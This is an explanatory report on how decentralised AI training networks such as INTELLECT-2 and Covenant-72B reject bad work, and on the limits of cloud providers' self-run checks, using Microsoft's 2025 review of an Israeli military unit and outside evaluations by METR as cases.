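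## Rejecting bad work in decentralised AI networks

Some networks pay strangers for AI computing and reject work that fails a check. Node owners may be anonymous and use whatever hardware they have, so the networks can't rely on contracts, inspections or attestations from a chipmaker. Having every node repeat all the work, as Bitcoin does, would also take too much computation.

Companies have published several methods for identifying bad work. Prime Intellect's TOPLOC compares a compact fingerprint of a model's internal values with the validator's own values. Gensyn's Verde gives the same job to at least two nodes and has a referee settle any disagreement. Gauntlet, which Templar AI developed for the Bittensor blockchain, measures whether a node's work improved the model, regardless of how the node did it.

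### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of internal values

A node that offers to run a particular model could save money by running a smaller or compressed one instead, or it could add hidden instructions to the user's prompt. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes from the numbers in the model's last layer, which determine the next token. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 produces 4,096 of these numbers for each token. Storing them all would take 8,192 bytes per token, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding differences between machines mostly affect small values.

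1. The node generates an answer. Every 32 tokens, it finds the 128 largest values and their positions in the list.
2. It calculates a polynomial, a formula with 128 coefficients that returns the right value for each position. The coefficients take up two bytes each. With two more bytes for decoding, the fingerprint is 258 bytes long.
3. The node submits the answer and its fingerprints.
4. The validator feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest values.
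5. It puts their positions into the node's polynomial and compares the results with its own values.

Computers store these numbers in two parts, an exponent that sets the rough size and a mantissa that holds the digits. For 16-bit numbers, the validator rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also rejects the work if the mean difference between the mantissas is more than 10 or the median is more than 8.

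In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest work never had more than 28 mismatched exponents, even when the node and the validator used different chips or software. Changing the prompt produced at least 67 mismatches, and changing the model produced at least 125. The limit of 38 therefore separated honest from altered work in every case.

### How INTELLECT-2 used it

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The company started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and improved it by reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, using software to mark the answers.

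Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, explain that outside nodes generated the answers while a trusted cluster did the training. Generation took about 4.5 times as much computing as training, so the outside nodes did roughly four-fifths of the work. Each step of the run went as follows:

1. The training cluster sent out the latest weights, a 62-gigabyte file that took 14 minutes on average to reach the nodes. Each node checked the file's hash.
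2. A formula based partly on the node's address chose its problems, so that it couldn't pick easy ones.
3. The node uploaded its answers and their fingerprints. Producing the fingerprints slowed it down by only about 1%.
4. Trusted validators checked a random sample, usually within a minute. Besides the fingerprints, they checked that the node had used the right problems, that its answers had not stopped too early, and that the model would plausibly have chosen those tokens.
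5. The training cluster used the accepted files. If a file failed, the network removed the node and slashed it, meaning that it took money the node had deposited.

The network therefore didn't have to trust the nodes, but the nodes had to trust the validators.

More than 800 nodes took part, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). These nodes probably had far fewer owners. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or username, including at least one of their co-authors.

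Correctly generated answers do not guarantee a better model. The finished model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at maths and programming. Its score on problems from a 2024 maths contest rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Later tests by other researchers suggested that it was worse than QwQ-32B overall, though it was unclear whether decentralised training was the cause.

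### Verde: narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that if two nodes disagree about a result, their calculations must have diverged at some point. A referee who finds that point only has to recheck one small part of the work.

Suppose a customer pays two nodes to train a model for 8,000 steps. Each node submits a hash of its result and saves its progress at regular intervals. If the hashes match, the customer accepts the result. If they differ, the procedure continues:

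1. Each node sends the referee hashes of 20 saved states, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The nodes repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20 steps. They then repeat the disputed 20 and send a hash for each one, which narrows the dispute to a single step.
3. The nodes repeat that step and send hashes for every operation in it, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
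4. If the nodes disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the model's design. If they disagree about the inputs, the earlier hashes show which node is right. Only if they agree on both and still get different results does the referee have to calculate anything.
5. The referee rejects the result of the node that made the error.

Each node repeats 400 + 20 + 1 = 421 steps, or about 5.3% of the job. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the customer could act as referee on a modest machine.

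The referee will accept the correct result if at least one node is honest, but if all the nodes submit the same wrong result, no dispute begins and the customer accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore say that the method needs a broad range of providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as providers using the same data centre might.

An honest node could also lose a dispute if its chip rounded numbers differently. To prevent this, Gensyn wrote RepOps, a set of programs that always add numbers in the same order. The 2025 version worked only on a single chip with 32-bit numbers, while developers usually train large models on many chips with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Gensyn's later OPEN-1B model was exactly reproducible but still small.

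Arun and colleagues tested the speed of RepOps on existing models with 66 million to 8 billion parameters. They did not train a new model on a network of strangers' computers. They left payments and penalties to future work, along with a version in which a program on a blockchain acts as referee.

### Gauntlet: paying for improvement

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people for contributing AI models and for evaluating other people's. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes it as the largest decentralised AI project by market value, at about $2.12 billion. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) used Bittensor to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, in a training run that anyone could join without approval.

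All nodes started each training round with the same weights. Each node trained its copy on data that included a portion assigned only to that node, then uploaded an update, a compressed description of its proposed changes to the weights.

The validator first made quick checks on many nodes. It looked at whether the update had arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the node's copy of the model was up to date. It then chose five nodes at random for a fuller test, based on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text:

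improvement = loss before the update − loss after the update

Suppose a validator finds that a node's update lowers the loss by 0.002 on random text and by 0.003 on the data assigned to that node. The larger improvement on the assigned data suggests that the node trained on it. A node that copied someone else's update would show no such advantage over many rounds.

Improvements vary a lot from round to round, so the validator also ranks the nodes with a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It multiplies this rating by a running measure of how consistently the node has done better on its assigned data. Each time a node fails a quick check, the validator reduces that measure by a quarter, so about 32% of it remains after four failures in quick succession.

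A node's score determines both whether its update is used and how much it earns. The network averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring nodes and ignored the rest. Pay rises with the square of a node's lead over the lowest score, so a node with twice the lead earns four times as much. This encourages people to run one strong node instead of several weak ones.

Unlike TOPLOC and Verde, Gauntlet lets a node depart from its instructions if this helps the model. For example, a node that trains on twice as much data as instructed deserves more pay. Lidin and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage over checks that require one particular calculation.

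The 1.2-billion-parameter run lasted 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0% on a common-sense test, the same as a conventionally trained model of the same size. The comparison is imprecise because the nodes chose how much data to process. Lidin and colleagues estimate that the nodes processed 100 to 200 billion tokens in total, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

### From 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters

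*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The researchers call it the largest run of its kind in both compute and model size. At least 70 participants contributed, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

The nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing. Ordinary internet connections were fast enough because the nodes compressed the updates to less than 1/146 of their original size.

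Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly ahead of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 65.6%. But it scored lower than Llama 2 on five of the other six tests. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to ordinary models of 2023 or 2024. The training run therefore showed that a network of strangers could train a usable large model, though one well behind the frontier.

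In the average round, 24.4 nodes were active and the network used the updates of 16.9. The network accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately attracted a few extra nodes to replace any that dropped out. Some of the unused updates failed a check, but others may have been good work for which there was no room, so the 31% that went unused does not measure how much work Gauntlet found to be bad.

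### Error rates, costs and penalties

| | TOPLOC | Verde | Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad work detected | 100% in tests | All, if one node is honest and results are exactly reproducible | No published rate |
| Honest work rejected | 0% in tests | None, under the same conditions | No published rate |
| Extra cost for nodes | About 1% in INTELLECT-2 | At least two nodes do the whole job, and RepOps adds 58–374% | Nodes may do work that the network doesn't use |
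| Cost of checking | 81 milliseconds in one test; up to 100 times faster than generation | One operation per dispute | Five nodes fully tested per round in the 1.2-billion-parameter run |
| Penalty | Slashing and removal in INTELLECT-2 | Not yet specified | Lower pay, and the update is left out |

TOPLOC's results were perfect, but Ong and colleagues chose its limits after studying errors from the same tests. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and they expect slight changes to a model or prompt to be much harder to detect. Jaghouar and colleagues are more confident and write that TOPLOC reliably detects compressed models.

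Verde requires much more computing. With RepOps, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 takes 67% longer, so two nodes together use about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. This is still far less than for a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original work.

Lidin and colleagues tested Gauntlet by simulating three nodes. The rating rose for the node that processed twice as much data and fell for the one working from an outdated model. The test shows that the ranking responds to useful work, but not how often the validator would miss a malicious node. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour could go undetected. The network limits the damage by scaling the updates so that no single one can dominate the average.

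Slashing makes it possible to check only a sample, because the possible loss can outweigh the gain from cheating. If the check always works, cheating is unprofitable when:

D > s ÷ c

D is the deposit, s is what the node saves by cheating on one file, and c is the chance that the validator checks that file. If cheating saves $1 and the validator checks 5% of files, the deposit has to be more than $20.

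Honest nodes face the same penalty when a check wrongly rejects their work. One of Ong and colleagues' experiments used 400 prompts. If a check rejects no honest work in 400 independent tests, its true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an honest node that submitted 1,000 files and had 50 of them checked would have a 31% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. A network that removes nodes after one failure therefore needs either a much lower false rejection rate or a way for nodes to appeal.

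Gauntlet doesn't take a deposit from the nodes that train the model, but Bittensor's validators have to put up money, which they can lose if they evaluate the work dishonestly or carelessly.

### What a pass establishes

A pass under TOPLOC is strong evidence that the node ran the named model on the named prompt. Verde shows that a node ran the specified program correctly, provided at least one node was honest. Gauntlet shows that an update made the model better at predicting a sample of text.

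None of these methods checks whether a model is safe. If the specified program trains a model to help with cyberattacks, a node that runs it correctly will still pass. Gauntlet would also reward an update that improved a dangerous ability, as long as the model's predictions improved. INTELLECT-2's nodes ran model-written programs in isolation, which protected the machines but did not test the model's safety.

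Validators could apply a published safety condition only if it were as exact as the rules they apply now. Like the safety-test rule described earlier, it would have to specify the weights, test and pass mark. Honest validators would have to reach the same verdict, or at least know how often they would differ. They would also need access to the weights and the test questions, which is difficult if either is secret. Finally, the network would have to agree on who could change the condition and what would happen to work that failed.

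### Who could stop a decentralised run

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many owners contribute chips without central coordination. Both depend on methods that let machines exchange updates less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes such methods, which Google DeepMind is developing for its own use.

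A regulator can still question the company behind a distributed run, but a fully decentralised run would have no such company and no provider able to end it by closing one account. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem. They also warn that a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that each part fell below a reporting threshold. The companies would have to share information to detect this, and they judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

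No training system was yet fully decentralised. INTELLECT-2 relied on a central program to assign work, on trusted validators and on its training cluster. In the 1.2-billion-parameter Gauntlet run, the validator with the largest deposit decided which updates counted. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service. A regulator could have intervened at any of these points, although Prime Intellect, which developed INTELLECT-2, plans to remove its central coordinator.

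Bittensor's participants disagree about how decentralised it is. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the network and said co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to its part of the network. Steeves replied that he did not have the power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The dispute matters for oversight because a person who can stop the payments can probably stop most of the work. Covenant has since begun building its own computing network, according to IQ.wiki.

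### How far the networks are from the frontier

The size of the runs suggests that the problem is not yet urgent. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about 1/21 of the EU's threshold and 1/210 of California's. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised models had used about 1/1,000 as much computing as the largest frontier models.

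However, Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers this technically feasible but doubts that the networks will assemble enough chips this decade. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

Decentralised runs could reach legal thresholds long before they reach the frontier. Another 20-fold increase in training compute from Covenant-72B would bring a run almost exactly to the EU threshold, around spring 2027 at the past rate of growth. The developer would then have legal duties, but regulators might struggle to decide which of 70 participants was the developer.

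Checks on individual cloud customers would also miss most participants. The new US rule on remote access requires licences from about 333 B200s. Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 active nodes, so if each had eight B200s, the entire network had about 195 and would have stayed below the threshold even if all the chips had been in one data centre.

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), a report by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen for the Decentralization Research Center, found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training were still concentrated, but that working alternatives existed everywhere else.

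### The case for and against wider ownership

Supporters of these networks want to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Kryś and colleagues take this argument seriously and add that decentralised training could use private data, such as car sensor readings, without the owners handing it over. Countries could also build a model together while keeping their data at home.

The networks have also contributed a practical verification method. A validator in INTELLECT-2 could check a stranger's work in far less time than it took to produce, without inspecting the machine or trusting its manufacturer. The validator needs its own copy of the weights, so the method would be much harder to use for a frontier developer that keeps its weights secret.

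Critics worry that once capable models no longer depend on large providers, more people could build them and governments would have fewer places to intervene. Kryś and colleagues suggest that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve, but they do not judge whether decentralisation is good or bad overall.

The most sceptical position is that governing AI through compute cannot work at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over computers and networks. The survey also warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

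Kryś and colleagues reply that the new methods change where the chips can be, but not how many a developer needs. Large companies can adopt the same methods and will still have far more chips. Export controls also remain relevant, because a network of strangers still has to get its chips. Covenant-72B supports this point, since its participants needed servers with eight of Nvidia's advanced chips, which few hobbyists own. INTELLECT-2 supports it less well, because its nodes only had to generate answers, and some of that work could run on consumer chips.

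## The limits of checks that providers run themselves

When a cloud company checks a customer itself, it usually decides what counts as a violation, searches its own records and announces the result. Microsoft did this in 2025, when it disabled some of its services for an Israeli military unit. Outsiders know more about this case than most because journalists obtained some of Microsoft's internal documents. By contrast, the network that trained INTELLECT-2 used published rules to reject bad work.

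A provider's announcement that it refused a customer is stronger evidence than an announcement that it cleared one, because refusing means giving up revenue and the customer can publicly dispute the decision. A provider can report finding no violation without giving up anything, and outsiders who doubt the result rarely have their own records to compare it with.

### Microsoft's two reviews

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, which followed concerns about the use of its technology in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

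On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the Israeli military's Unit 8200, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The journalists had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and seen leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that by July Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio. It was unclear how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200.

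Microsoft replied that it had not been aware of any use of its services to surveil civilians. Nine days later it announced a second review because the article had raised "additional and precise allegations". The law firm Covington & Burling would conduct the review with help from technical consultants.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the defence ministry. The reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper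 and said its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft had said in May that it also cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supported. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote.

The two reviews had different results even though neither relied on the customer's files. The main change was that outsiders had told Microsoft what to look for before the second review. A provider normally knows how much storage it sells and where, so Microsoft probably had some of the relevant evidence during the first review. But it could not have known from storage figures alone that the files were recorded phone calls.

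A rule limiting how many chips a customer may rent would be much easier for a provider to check, because its billing records show the number. A rule about what the customer does with a model is hard to check for the same reason as Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance.

### Evidence that nobody else can test

Covington finished its work after Smith's announcement, and its factual findings did not change, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Hiring a law firm added a second reviewer, but Microsoft chose the firm and wrote the public account. Outsiders have no records to check that account against, just as they cannot check Fleet Intelligence results that Nvidia keeps private.

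The parties' statements are also hard to reconcile. After the investigation appeared, the Israeli military denied that it was working or had worked with Microsoft to store or process data. Microsoft's records showed that the defence ministry was using its storage. The military may have meant something narrower, such as joint work by engineers, but +972 Magazine's sources described such work too. A signed record of what ran on the machines could settle some of this.

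A provider's headquarters may not know what its local staff know. One intelligence source told the journalists that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer signs of the project's purpose than the documents gave. Microsoft denied that its leadership was involved in or supported the surveillance project. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that the company examined whether local employees had fully informed its leadership. The subsidiary's general manager later left, and Microsoft placed the office under its French management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

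Microsoft has since promised to review how it oversees employees' security clearances outside the US. Clearances could limit a provider's own check if the employees who understand a customer's project are not allowed to describe it to the colleagues investigating it.

### Commercial interest in the customer

Microsoft estimated in 2023 that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the documents described by +972 Magazine. A large AI developer can be worth as much. In the earlier example, a customer used 10,000 H200s for 292 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the provider would receive:

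10,000 × 24 × 292 × $3 ≈ $210 million

A provider that refused this training run would lose the income immediately, while other people would suffer most of any harm from allowing it.

Some providers also have a financial stake in the developers they would check. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that refused its partner's work could lose rental income and some of the value of its investment. Google also develops Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude, so it has reasons to be lenient with Anthropic as an investor and strict with it as a rival. Without access to the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether either motive affected a decision.

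Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that competition authorities in the US and the UK were already examining such relationships. The researchers expected new duties for compute providers to have little effect on competition, because the duties would cover only workloads costing at least tens of millions of dollars. This threshold would protect small companies from compliance costs, but providers' conflict of interest is greatest with their largest customers.

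When a developer owns its data centre, the customer, provider and verifier are all the same company. Heim and colleagues propose treating the data centre as a compute provider, which would give it legal duties. But if nobody outside the company can check its records, the government still depends on the developer's own report.

### Refusals without full reasons or an appeal

Smith said Microsoft based its decision on the principle that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. But he did not list the disabled services or say outright that the ministry had broken its contract. Other customers therefore cannot tell how much evidence Microsoft would need before cutting them off, and the public cannot tell whether it would treat another military the same way.

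The digital-rights group EFF complained that Microsoft had not yet disclosed the full scope of its findings, exactly which services it had suspended, or what safeguards remained. In May 2026, EFF joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish the findings. Microsoft's final summary still refers only to "specific cloud storage and AI services and technologies". The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the summary did not mention the departures from Microsoft Israel.

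Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service. But the company that made the decision would also have judged the reply, and in its summary Microsoft mentions no independent body that could overturn the decision.

Even an accurate classifier used for automated checks sometimes mistakes other work for training, as Rahman and Tajdari's did. A defence ministry investigated because of such a mistake can afford lawyers and other suppliers, but a small company may depend on one provider and have no idea which reading triggered the investigation.

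A customer may face two sets of private rules at once. *Beyond Training* gives the example of Anthropic's models on Google's cloud, where Google runs its own filter for suspected child abuse images on top of Anthropic's filtering. A second filter can catch what the first misses, but a business using the model cannot configure or appeal against such extra controls. One platform may also answer a request that another refuses.

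### What a single provider cannot cover

Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft disabled anything. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian extracts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft's refusal may therefore have changed where the recordings were stored without ending the surveillance, much as partial refusal on Ethereum delayed transactions without blocking them.

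AI developers can also use several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons. If a developer performs 4 × 10^25 operations of one training run at each of three providers, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold, but each provider could truthfully report that it saw no run that large.

Other gaps would remain even if the large cloud companies shared their records:

- Developers that own data centres may have no outside supplier to check them.
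- Countries that do not take part may host work that providers elsewhere would refuse. Heim and colleagues consider multilateral adoption essential for this reason, but expect other governments to worry about privacy and about American oversight of their data.
- Data centres with Chinese-made chips do not depend on US export licences or Nvidia's software, so checks attached to either do not reach them.
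- People can run models with downloadable weights on their own hardware, where no provider sees the work. Stricter checks in the cloud would leave this use untouched.

These gaps affect both safety and fairness. A company that rents from a strict provider may face checks that a richer competitor with its own data centre avoids.

### Which controls work, and against whom

*Beyond Training*, which Samar Ansari published in September 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference. Ansari began with 27 candidates and merged those that overlapped. To stay on the list, a mechanism needed an academic source that explained how it could work and company documentation that either described it or revealed a relevant gap.

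Ansari gave each mechanism one of four readiness ratings, based mainly on what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI documented in May 2026. Ansari chose the less optimistic rating when in doubt between two.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial basis already in use (15) | Token counts; reasoning and cache accounting; region of service; account identity and request logs | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of sources used; visible reasoning | Access licences; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolation of tools; suspension or shutdown |
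| Possible in about 2–3 years (2) | Logs of which "experts" in a model handle a request | Attested inference | None |
| Needs about 5–10 years of research (2) | None | Zero-knowledge proofs; certificates for each output | None |
| Speculative (1) | Energy and cost of each request | None | None |

In the first row, "commercial basis" means that a major company already uses the underlying technology, often for billing, preventing abuse or allocating capacity. A regulator could not necessarily rely on the result. For example, companies offer reports of capability tests, but the three companies whose reporting tools Ansari examined do not sign the reports cryptographically, so an outsider still has to trust whoever produced them.

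Ansari then rated every mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of capability. A deployer is an organisation that runs a model and offers it to others. The number of mechanisms rated adequate falls quickly as the adversary becomes more capable:

| Capability of the adversary | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
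| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Ansari rated attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits partly adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer, and the other 17 mechanisms inadequate. The main reason for the low ratings is that such a deployer can run models on its own machines, where a commercial platform's filters, logs and account suspensions do not apply. Attestation and signed tool calls rely on signatures that are hard to forge, though a state might compromise the keys behind them. Rate limits still matter if the deployer needs a commercial platform to reach many customers.

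The 17 controls include zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for each output, which Ansari marked down because no company offers them yet. The result therefore describes the controls available in 2026, and better ones could change it.

### What the reliability check shows

A second engineer independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second rated the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning, one step less ready than the first did.

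Ansari measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed 71.4% of the time. Given how often each of them used each rating, chance alone would have produced 38.8%:

(0.714 − 0.388) ÷ (1 − 0.388) ≈ 0.53

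Ansari's main figure is higher, at 0.74, because it uses a version of kappa that treats one-step differences as minor. With only seven mechanisms, one more match would have raised it to 0.87.

The check suggests that another engineer who reads the same descriptions will judge readiness in much the same way. It does not test the descriptions, which Ansari wrote after searching the companies' documentation for keywords without reading all of it. It also does not cover the ratings against adversaries, which Ansari assigned alone. One of these looks inconsistent because attestation is rated adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against one of low capability, who should be easier to stop.

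The finding about state-level deployers depends less on individual ratings, because a platform cannot suspend an account or filter an answer on machines it does not run.

Ansari also considered who would operate these controls. Ten of the twenty would be primary tools for a cloud platform that sets conditions for the models and customers it hosts, compared with seven for a national regulator and five under an international agreement. Industry self-regulation has only one, visible reasoning, which companies can agree to provide without a law. Ansari thinks attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and output certificates cannot work under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside authority. This result depends partly on Ansari's definition of self-regulation, which excludes independent certification bodies. But it means that platforms can have a lot of practical control while giving outsiders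 little reason to trust how they use it.

### The case for private checks

The strongest practical argument for provider-run checks is speed. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the Guardian's article by applying its existing terms, without waiting for a court or a new law. That was too slow to stop the customer from moving its data, but a public investigation could easily have taken longer. A provider that sees a dangerous workload in progress could suspend it the same day.

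Checks that providers run themselves also protect confidentiality. Customers will not rent a provider's machines if any complaint can expose their files, and developers have similar concerns about their models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, while details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. Voluntary checks also raise fewer constitutional problems in the US than government-ordered searches.

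Providers know their own hardware and what normal use looks like, and they can act on every request that passes through their systems. Heim and colleagues point out that laws already require providers to detect and report child abuse material. Under such laws, the companies do much of the detection themselves.

All of this supports letting the provider investigate first and suspend urgent cases, but it does not require the provider to keep its criteria secret or make its decision final.

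### Outside assessors at AI developers

Anthropic has tried to give outsiders more access while protecting confidential information. On 15 October 2026 it announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. It also said that evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

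METR had worked under tighter control at OpenAI earlier in the year. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers at least knew that OpenAI could have influenced the text.

| | Covington at Microsoft, 2025 | METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
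|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor could examine | Business records, but not the customer's files | The model, its unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | Internal data and tools, and interviews with staff |
| Who published the findings | Microsoft, in a summary | METR | METR |
| Company's control over publication | Microsoft wrote the account | Review and approval | Redactions, but no veto |

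METR published an assessment on 5 November that tested these terms. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and had held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

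In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR, calculating from the private figures, found that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched the central estimate, but from it alone, readers could not have known how close that estimate was to 2.

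METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's review is an independent check because METR could test the evidence, but readers cannot repeat the analysis and have to trust METR's judgement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the new arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

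A short statement about redactions can help readers judge how much is missing from a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Applying this to compute providers

An outside auditor at a cloud company would need to examine the customers the company cleared as well as those it refused to serve. An auditor who reviewed only the customers Microsoft had cut off would have missed the defence ministry until September 2025. The auditor should also choose which cases to review.

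Suppose a provider has cleared 400 large customers and was wrong about eight of them. If the auditor re-examines 50 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the eight is:

1 − (392/400 × 391/399 × … × 343/351) ≈ 66%

This assumes nothing about whether the auditor would recognise the mistake. Microsoft's first review also involved an outside firm, which found no violation.

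Customer confidentiality makes auditing a cloud provider harder than METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic can show an assessor its own records, but a cloud provider would be sharing information about its customers. The provider could require customers to consent to an audit before renting a large cluster, and show the auditor only usage records unless the auditor had a specific question after reading them. The provider could answer some of those questions using hardware attestation, without revealing the customer's data.

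Published criteria would let outsiders compare decisions. A provider could publish its rules, the kinds of evidence it accepts, the possible penalties, and how many customers it investigated, cleared and refused. The details of its classifiers have to stay secret, so it could show those only to the auditor. The criteria also have to be specific. Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all filter outputs but in different ways, so a promise to "filter harmful outputs" means something different at each company.

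The provider could still suspend a workload immediately, but give the customer written reasons and a deadline for an independent decision on any appeal. If the possible harm is severe, the suspension could stay in place during the appeal. An organisation separate from the provider might decide the appeal, following Ansari's comparison with aviation. Airlines, their regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations, which makes it harder for an airline to suppress a report about its own failure.

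Microsoft's changes since the case are mostly internal. It is strengthening its reviews before national security contracts, reviewing its policies more regularly, and giving staff more guidance. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel, which might have brought the problem to headquarters sooner. But none of the announced steps gives outsiders the right to test a decision or customers the right to an independent appeal.
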